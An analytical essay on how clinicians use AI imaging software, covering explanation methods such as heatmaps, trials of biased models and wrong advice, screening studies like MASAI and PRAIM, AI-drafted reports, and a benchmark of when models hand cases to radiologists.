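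Because of their name, counterfactual explanations are easily confused with Pearl's counterfactuals about patients. Editing the image is an intervention on the program's input, so it shows cause and effect only in the program. Erasing the drain from the picture may change the output from "collapsed lung" to "normal", but the patient's lung is still collapsed. Similarly, editing the coughing woman's x-ray cannot show whether she would stop coughing if her pneumonia went away.

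Ud Din and colleagues consider counterfactual images and other example-based explanations more promising than heatmaps. The strongest study they cite, by Mertes and colleagues, randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two heatmap-like methods. Counterfactual images scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and people can be very satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them catch an error.

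Two smaller studies by Cabitza and colleagues come closer to testing safety. In one, ten clinicians relied on the program more appropriately when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose modestly, from 78.8% to 80.9%. Showing evidence against a diagnosis at least prompts the clinician to consider what else could explain the finding.

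### A model with a built-in bias

In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps expose a shortcut. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest x-ray, which is much of the information that clinicians normally have. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a long-term lung disease) was the underlying cause.

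Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The trial's registration, reproduced by the website Syfrah, describes three biases:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the x-ray.

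Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. About half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap whenever a score exceeded 50 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% |
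| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% |

With the biased model, clinicians' accuracy was about two percentage points higher when they saw heatmaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even an improvement at the top of that interval would leave their accuracy at about 69%, lower than with no AI.

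The averages probably understate the harm, because they cover all three diagnoses and the bias affected only one. If clinicians did as well as usual on the other two, their accuracy on the biased diagnosis fell by about 34 points, three times the average drop of 11.3.

Some of the heatmaps contained clues that the model was wrong. The University of Michigan describes an x-ray of a patient without pneumonia on which the model highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, clearly outside the lungs. Although pneumonia doesn't show up in the collarbones, some clinicians still diagnosed it.

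One possible reason is that the participants didn't know what stray heat meant. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They also weren't radiologists, who might be quicker to suspect heat over bone. Or they may have barely looked at the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

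### Boxes that make advice more convincing

An explanation can also make advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest x-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggestion from a simulated AI assistant, which was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a global explanation, which was a typical x-ray of the suggested disease from another patient.

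| Explanation | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local (a box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (a typical x-ray) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped more than typical x-rays when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with boxed advice faster, whether or not it was correct. With a quarter of the advice wrong, average accuracy works out at about 75% with boxes and 70% with typical x-rays. A hospital could reasonably prefer boxes for helping readers use good advice, but not for exposing bad advice.

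The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Radiologists also prepared the explanations by hand to imitate those of a good program. A box that a radiologist drew to support a wrong diagnosis probably looked plausible, whereas a heatmap from a program that relies on a shortcut may at least look odd.

Some researchers expect explanations to increase the use of AI. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a study of lung nodules on CT scans, tested whether radiologists would use recommendations more often if they could see the reasoning behind them. More frequent use helps only if radiologists still reject the wrong recommendations.

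### What a heatmap adds to the prediction

To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the prediction it explains. Jin and colleagues did this in 2024 with 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din and colleagues report that the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the model's score is to each point in the image and averages the result over several copies of the image with added noise.

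The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the 0.8 points from the heatmap could be due to chance. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% got worse. If the rest were all corrections, a net gain of 0.8 points over 875 readings implies only about 18 changed decisions, so the heatmap made no difference to most readings.

Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results for explanations. They count 23 of 34 studies as positive for clinical decisions. That count is too high if it includes studies that compared explained AI with no AI. It also provides little evidence about errors, because only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong output. Of those six, the two by Cabitza and colleagues found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had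 mixed results.

One of the harmful results came from a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, who became less accurate as the program showed more detail about the tumour's location and its own confidence. In a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a more favourable result in its title, but its participants received only correct advice, so they had no errors to catch.

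Some explanations help readers catch particular errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and find mistakes there, but not evaluate how the software got from the lesions to a stage.

### Radiographers who changed their minds

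Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied how heatmaps and stated diagnoses change people's decisions. They gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three x-ray examinations each, from a set of 21 of the arm or hand. Participants first decided unaided whether anything was wrong, then saw a heatmap from an AI program, and finally saw the program's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The program had done well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

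| Program's diagnosis | Accuracy unaided | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Participants did better unaided on the examinations that the program got wrong, so they were well placed to catch its mistakes. Their accuracy on those examinations still fell by 4.8 points when they used the program, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6. Students said the program's diagnosis had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

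On examinations that showed an injury or disease, readers' accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis. The heatmap alone may have confused them, since they had to guess whether the bright area marked an abnormality or just the part of the image the model had used.

These figures are rough. Unaided accuracy was close to that of guessing, over 40% of the participants used a phone, and the heatmap always came first. The fall when the program was wrong may also be due to chance. The students in particular may have had little confidence in their answers, and qualified staff at a proper workstation would probably be less likely to abandon theirs.

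### Four errors to look for

Safeguards differ in which of the software's errors they can reveal. The software may mark the wrong place. It may rely on a visible shortcut, such as a chest drain, or an invisible one, such as a machine's noise. It may also detect a real finding but attribute it to the wrong illness, as when a patch of blood in the lung gets a high score for pneumonia.

| Safeguard | Misplaced mark | Visible shortcut | Invisible shortcut | Real finding, wrong illness |
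|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or counterfactual image | Yes | If the reader recognises it | Rarely | No |
| Unaided reading first | Yes | Only the resulting mistake | Only the resulting mistake | If the reader also records a cause |
| Confidence value, or withheld output | If the program is unsure | Rarely | Rarely | If the program is unsure |
| Warning or planted test case | Known faults only | Known faults only | Known faults only | Known faults only |
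| Local audit by subgroup | Yes | If someone recorded the cue | If someone recorded the group | If the reference standard includes the cause |

These entries describe what each safeguard could reveal in principle. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps could have revealed a visible shortcut, and mostly didn't.

### Reading first

A radiologist who records her own opinion before seeing the software's output can catch any mistake she wouldn't have made herself, even if she doesn't know what caused the error. To catch a wrong diagnosis, she would need to record what she thinks produced a patch on the image, not just that there is one.

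This may offer legal protection, but it is hard to say how many errors it catches. Rainey and colleagues' participants all answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, looked at each mammogram without the software's marks before seeing them. But the comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't isolate the effect of reading order. Researchers could isolate it by giving everyone the same cases and software, and choosing at random who sees the marks first.

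The main drawback is the extra time. Ten seconds per mammogram adds up to about 280 hours over 100,000 of them. Readers may also become attached to a wrong first opinion and reject a correct mark from the AI.

### Confidence values and withheld output

A confidence value helps only if it is well calibrated. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, the program reported 99.3% confidence in a reading that missed an abnormality. Shortcuts are likely to produce such errors, because a program that relies on a cue will report high confidence whenever the cue is present. Calibration alone isn't enough, since the reader still has to combine the value with her own opinion, and Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did that badly.

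A hospital could instead hide the program's output when it is uncertain. In the Michigan study of lung failure, the model's output was uncertain for 21% of the x-rays, which accounted for about 55% of its errors. Suppose a mammography program misses 10% of cancers and the same proportions apply. The earlier assumptions were that correct advice raises readers' sensitivity by 5 points and a miss by the program lowers it by 32. Under those assumptions, showing all the output raises sensitivity by 1.3 points. Hiding the uncertain 21% increases the gain to about 2.3 points, because readers lose some correct advice but avoid more than half of the wrong advice.

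That estimate combines numbers from different diseases, so it only illustrates how withholding could help. It also assumes that when the output is hidden, readers do as well as they would without the software. They might not if they take a blank screen to mean the software found nothing, so the screen should make clear that the software is giving no opinion.

Agarwal and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for withholding uncertain predictions, because their radiologists might have done better without the intermediate probabilities that misled them. Withholding these predictions does nothing about confident errors, which made up the other 45% of errors in the Michigan study.

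### Warnings, training and planted cases

Conti and colleagues recommend training radiologists about cognitive bias and using standard procedures for reading. This seems sensible, especially as two-thirds of Jabbour and colleagues' participants didn't know that AI could be biased in this way. But theirs is an opinion paper, and a clinician who knows that AI can be biased still doesn't know which flag to doubt. A specific warning, for instance that a program often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, would give her a reason to look again at particular x-rays, but someone has to discover the fault first.

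A general warning may only lower trust in all of a program's answers, whether right or wrong. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, average trust in the program fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale among both students and qualified radiographers, although nobody told them which of its answers were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learn when to rely on AI.

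Planted test cases would at least measure how often readers catch the AI's errors. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into x-rays of bags to check whether staff notice them. A hospital could add old scans with AI output known to be wrong to the radiologists' queue, and remove them before they reached any patient's record. Unlike a wrong-advice experiment, this would test readers during ordinary work. It could also test causal judgement if the planted scans came with a patient history and the hospital had later established what caused the finding.

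A hospital would need to plant nearly 100 cases with wrong suggestions to estimate the share that one radiologist catches, within 10 percentage points either way. At one case a week, that would take almost two years, and the software may have changed by then. Ten radiologists together, each reading planted cases at the same rate, could produce an estimate for the department in about ten weeks. Planting cases more often would be faster, but it would take time from real patients and might teach readers to expect errors.

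### Auditing the software locally

In an audit by subgroup, a hospital checks the software's output against a reference standard separately for different patient groups and machines. This is the only safeguard here that can directly expose an invisible shortcut, because it doesn't require anyone to see the cue in the image. Jabbour and colleagues' biased pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over. Many clinicians missed this pattern when they saw one patient at a time, but an auditor who listed the scores of 50 such patients would have noticed it at once.

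Real biases are weaker and need much more data to detect. If software detects 18 of 20 cancers in a subgroup, its true sensitivity there could be from about 68% to 99%. If 1% of patients have cancer and the subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients, the hospital needs around 20,000 scans to find those 20 cases. It must also check scans that the software didn't flag, or the audit won't find the cancers the software missed.

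Most audits would compare the software's flags with a label for the finding, such as "opacity present". Such an audit would count the software as correct when it flagged a patch of blood as an opacity, even if clinicians regularly treated such patients for pneumonia. To catch that error, the hospital would have to follow the patients and record what had caused each patch.

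## What happens in clinical use: trials, overrides and drafted reports

Most of the large studies of readers using imaging software on real patients come from breast screening, where later cancer diagnoses help researchers see what readers missed. Almost all of the evidence from clinical use concerns detection.

### Mammography's first programs

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that puts prompts on mammograms, in 1998. In 2001, American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, started paying more for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

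Some laboratory results had looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, 19 radiologists reread 120 old mammograms that screening had passed as negative, including 31 from women who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. With CAD, they also recalled more of the healthy women, 23.9% compared with 16.9% without it.

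A quarter of the women in that test had cancer, but in ordinary screening only about five in 1,000 do. If CAD had the same effects in ordinary screening, then for every 2,000 women screened, radiologists would find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women.

Studies of ordinary practice were discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes one by Fenton and colleagues (2007), who found that radiologists at community clinics were less accurate overall with CAD. A follow-up in 2011 found more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it:

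| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The last row suggests that CAD made the same radiologists miss more cancers, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the result comes from a subgroup. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms. Some worked at one clinic with CAD and another without, so the patients may have differed too.

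One reason for the disappointing results is the number of false marks. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would help find one more cancer per 1,000 women but would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the thousands of others.

CAD's record shows that hospitals can adopt software almost everywhere before anyone knows whether it helps. Current programs can make far fewer marks than CAD did, so we can't infer from its record that they will fail. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, blames much of CAD's poor record on how people evaluated it and read images with it.

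### The Swedish trial

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

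The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening could find more cancers just by detecting more harmless ones, so a fall in interval cancers is better evidence that the extra detection mattered.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. The difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc's headline presents it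 as a 12% cut.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The rise is statistically significant, but it is less informative than it looks because of how researchers calculate sensitivity here:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

The published figures imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without it. This matches the 29% increase in detection from an earlier report on the trial. Femtech Insider cites that increase along with a 44% cut in radiologists' reading. If all 77 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 339/(339 + 93), or 78.5%. Most of the improvement could therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

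The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), which is encouraging, although these counts are only descriptive. MASAI is good evidence that this arrangement can save a lot of reading without missing many more cancers. Because the trial randomized which women's mammograms went through the software, it measured the effect of an intervention in Pearl's sense. But the intervention was the whole arrangement, so the results don't show how often a radiologist noticed that a low score was wrong.

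### Germany's safety net

PRAIM, a German study, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It compared examinations in which at least one of the two readers used the AI software with those in which neither did (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opened them. As a safety net, it also showed an alert if a radiologist read an examination as normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

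After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a relative difference of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, respectively. Before adjustment, the detection gap was smaller, at 6.4 against 6.0, and recall was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 against 38.4.

The data needed adjusting because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data so that the groups were similar in who read the examinations and how many were tagged as normal. They also ran the analysis on a fake intervention, which should have shown no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. The small difference is reassuring, but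 its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. A randomised trial such as MASAI doesn't depend on this kind of correction.

PRAIM is more informative than MASAI about individual disagreements, because the researchers counted what happened after each alert:

| Stage in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
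| Reader had passed it, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Readers accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, 204 in all. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably slightly overstated, because for more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the software, and the other might have noticed some of the cancers without it.

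In the other 1,156 cases, the reader overrode the software. Nobody knows yet how many of those decisions were right, because the alerts didn't lead to recalls and a cancer might take years to appear.

### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

Readers also sometimes caught cancers the software missed. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where readers did not use the software, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000.

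The tag may have reassured readers into missing cancers, as the absence of marks did in the laboratory. Readers found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the comparison group's detection rate. If reassurance explains the difference, the tag led them to miss about 16 cancers, while the safety net led them to find 204. But readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't fit with reassurance. The counts are also small, and they come from the unadjusted groups.

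The overall detection rate can't show whether readers missed cancers because of a tag, since a large gain from alerts can hide a small loss from tags. PRAIM's figures also leave out any cancer that both the software and the readers missed, because the study hasn't yet reported interval cancers.

Radiologists in the AI group read about 7,700 examinations tagged as normal for each cancer they found among them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had skipped these examinations, they would have had 56.7% fewer to read, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group.

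Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a similar simulation on 30,724 Norwegian examinations. It cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. When a programme has two people read each examination, cutting reading by more than half means that no person reads some women's images.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the 39-month follow-up gave many cancers time to appear. When the researchers then ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found that the data had shifted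 and they needed to reset the cut-off. If software were clearing scans alone, a shift like that could cause missed cancers for some time before anyone noticed.

### Would this cancer ever have harmed her?

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. The scan gave good reason for suspicion and the biopsy correctly identified the cells as cancerous, but the patient may go through surgery or radiotherapy that does no good.

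Whether this has happened to a woman depends on whether she would ever have become ill if nobody had found the cancer. This is a counterfactual question about cause in one person, like whether a patient would still have back pain without a bulging disc. Doctors can partly test the disc question, for example with a nerve block, but once they have removed a cancer, no one can observe what it would have done.

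The question matters for PRAIM because many of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond a milk duct. Some of these become invasive and some never do. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. So DCIS made up about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000. Lehman and colleagues had also found more DCIS with CAD (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000) but no more invasive cancer.

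A higher score from the software doesn't mean that a cancer is more dangerous. The developers of PRAIM's software took their training labels from radiologists' reports, annotations and biopsies, which record whether tissue was malignant but not how it would have developed. Harmless cancers carry the same label as deadly ones, so the software learns to find both. A radiologist can't be certain whether a particular woman's cancer is dangerous either, because its size and type indicate only how likely that is.

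Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis for a group. Suppose that AI-supported reading finds 100 more cancers than ordinary reading in one round of a randomised trial, and that both groups then have identical screening for many years (the numbers are invented). If the software only found cancers sooner, the other group will catch up as its cancers grow, and the totals will converge. If the AI group is still 30 ahead after all the slow cancers have had time to appear, then

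$$\text{overdiagnosed share} = \frac{\text{lasting excess of cancers}}{\text{extra cancers found at first}} = \frac{30}{100}$$

Even then, nobody could say which 30 women had the harmless cancers.

The MASAI trial shows why this takes time. Screening detected about 77 more cancers in its AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never.

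Any cancers in the 1,156 examinations where PRAIM's readers rejected the alert were left alone unless the other reader raised them, so these examinations may also provide rare evidence of how such cancers develop without treatment. But readers presumably rejected the least worrying alerts, so these women aren't directly comparable to the 204.

### Disagreements over lung clots

The most detailed record of radiologists overriding software comes from CT scans for clots in the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied radiologists who went from rejecting 30% of the software's flags to rejecting 12%. They also examined how often the radiologists and the software disagreed in each direction, and what later scans showed.

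Over the whole period, radiologists rejected about 16% of flags and diagnosed a clot on only 2–3% of the scans that the software had cleared. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept an all-clear more readily than a flag, but much of the gap arises because the software flagged only about one scan in ten. Radiologists rejected a flag on 1.7% of all scans and diagnosed an unflagged clot on 1.6%, so the two kinds of override were almost equally common.

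Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, but this range may exaggerate how much they really differ. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which means around seven flags a year, so a few unusual patients could produce a very high or low rejection rate.

The software also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over its heatmap preview of the suspected clot. The quarter of radiologists who did this least (for 8% of flags on average) rejected 19% of flags, as did the quarter who did it most (for 45%). The radiologists in between, who did it for about 26% of flags, rejected only 9%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who seldom look at the preview rely on their own reading, while those who often look at it find reasons to reject false flags. This is plausible, but nobody checked which rejections were correct.

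Second scans within 30 days give a partial check. The published percentages and test statistics imply these numbers of patients:

| First scan | Patients rescanned | Second scan: both report a clot | Second scan: neither does | Second scan: only the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected the software's flag | 26 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot the software hadn't flagged | 48 | 7 | 26 | 15 |

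A second scan can't establish whether the first was read correctly, so the top row doesn't show that 17 rejections were right and 8 were wrong. Even when the radiologist and the software had both reported a clot on the first scan, they both reported one again in only 36% of second scans. Clots can dissolve with treatment, so a clear second scan doesn't prove that the first reading was wrong. A clot on the second scan may also have formed since the first.

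Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days, and doctors probably chose them because something still seemed wrong. The second scan was clear for 87% of those whom both the AI and the radiologist had originally cleared, compared with 65% of those whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected. Some of the rejected flags therefore probably marked real clots, although flagged patients may also have been more likely to develop a new clot.

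The records don't show whether the fall in rejections came from learning or from deference, and the diagnosis rate doesn't fit either explanation neatly. If radiologists had simply begun to accept flags they used to reject, an 18-point fall should have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, which stayed near 10%, but monthly rates ranged from 7% to 14%, enough to hide a two-point rise. Death rates also stayed roughly the same, but few patients' diagnoses depended on an override, so a small harm or benefit wouldn't show up there.

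Pesapane advises radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the software or accept its answer over their own. After a year, a department would have its own record of where the software fails. As the clot scans show, the record would be much more useful if it also included how each patient's illness turned out.

### Software that drafts the report

A drafting system writes a whole report for the radiologist to edit and sign. It builds the text in small pieces, roughly a word at a time, and estimates how likely each word is given the image, any patient history it has received and the words so far:

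$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{image, history}) = \prod_i P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{image, history, earlier words})$$

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Harrison.ai, describes how its developers trained one such system. They started with a general language model and trained it further on radiology reports. They then trained a second component to read images, using about 6 million pairs of images and reports. It learned to match each image with its own report and not with others, including some "hard negatives", which are wrong reports that closely resemble the right one. Finally, they trained the system on questions and answers about scans, written as clinical conversations.

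The system still learns associations, but its output looks like an interpretation. For the coughing woman, it might write that the patch in her lung is "consistent with pneumonia", which proposes a cause. It learned from reports by radiologists who had thought about causes, and it reproduces the wording that usually goes with images like hers.

Giving the system the patient's history could make the draft report more accurate, but it creates a new way to count evidence twice. Suppose the patient's doctor writes "fever, suspected pneumonia" on the request. The system has learned that such requests tend to go with reports of pneumonia, so it is more likely to draft one. If the radiologist leaves that wording in, the doctor may take the report as independent confirmation of a suspicion that influenced it.

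### The evidence on drafts

The largest claims about drafted reports come from the companies that make the software. Aidoc announced results for its drafting system, First Read, in late November 2026. According to *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), specialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT and chest x-ray cases without knowing which ones their colleagues had written using First Read.

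| Reports with a discrepancy likely to matter clinically | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest x-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Hiding the use of First Read from the reviewers kept their opinion of AI out of the ratings, but it doesn't make the two sets of cases comparable. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it on easier scans. Aidoc also calls the study preliminary, and the product is still investigational.

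The rates also depend on what reviewers count as important. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a program for scoring drafted reports, notes that radiologists disagree about this. On one set of body CT reports, the rank correlation between experts' counts of significant errors was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reviewers who don't know which reports had AI help should be equally strict with both kinds, so their disagreement casts more doubt on the size of the rates than on which one is lower.

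Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which belongs to the American company Radiology Partners, says that its models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations under a research protocol by 22 October 2026, and were drafting more than 37,000 a day. In tests on 237,905 past examinations, the models found additional problems that expert panels confirmed, about 40% more on average across 50 conditions. The company's announcement gives no matching figure for problems that the original radiologists reported and the models missed.

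Mosaic also says that 3.7% of its drafts for x-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints contained a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' original reports. If both figures are right, radiologists could sign every draft without reading it and the error rate would still fall. So an improvement like the one Aidoc reports can't show that radiologists are checking the drafts. The errors in a signed report come from two places:

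$$\text{errors signed} = \text{draft errors the reader leaves in} + \text{errors the reader adds}$$

A low total could mean that readers catch many mistakes or that the drafts contained few. The difference matters if the drafts get worse when the software is used with a new scanner or on an unfamiliar disease. If Mosaic's 3.7% rate of clinically significant errors applied to all 37,000 drafts a day, radiologists would have to catch about 1,400 such errors daily.

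Mosaic says that it tracks how often radiologists keep or change the drafted findings so that it can spot over-reliance, but its announcement doesn't give the rate. A low rate of changes would be ambiguous anyway, because the drafts may have been good. Planted test cases would be more informative here too, especially if some of the drafts gave the wrong cause for a finding. A radiologist who confirms that there is a patch in the lung could easily leave "consistent with pneumonia" beside it when the patient's history points to a tumour.

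Years of editing AI-drafted reports might also weaken the skill needed to edit them. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational and involved a different task, so it is only weak evidence of what might happen in radiology.

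### Knowing when to hand over

A drafting system would be safer if it could identify the scans it should leave to a person. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested general AI models for this ability with RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 radiology cases. Each model gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

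Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, The Decoder reports. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over. Freely downloadable models and those trained for medicine tended to answer almost everything and were often wrong. The research team says several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

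Naming a diagnosis is closer to causal judgement than marking a spot is, but RadLE's cases don't represent ordinary work. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which introduced the first version, describes its cases as deliberately difficult and chosen to separate experts from novices. Radiologists got 83% of that version right and the best model about 30%. Models have since closed most of that gap in accuracy, but they have improved less at predicting when they are likely to be wrong.

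The scoring rule has an odd feature. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, and it stakes c points on it, its expected score is

$$p\,c - (1-p)\,c = (2p - 1)\,c$$

This is positive whenever p is above one half. If lower confidence only means a smaller stake, a model will maximise its score by claiming full confidence in any answer it thinks is more likely right than wrong, whether it is 51% or 99% sure. A model can therefore score highly even if its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

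A hospital would also need to choose its own threshold for handing over cases. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong diagnosis did nine times as much harm, the software should hand over every case in which it was less than 90% sure.
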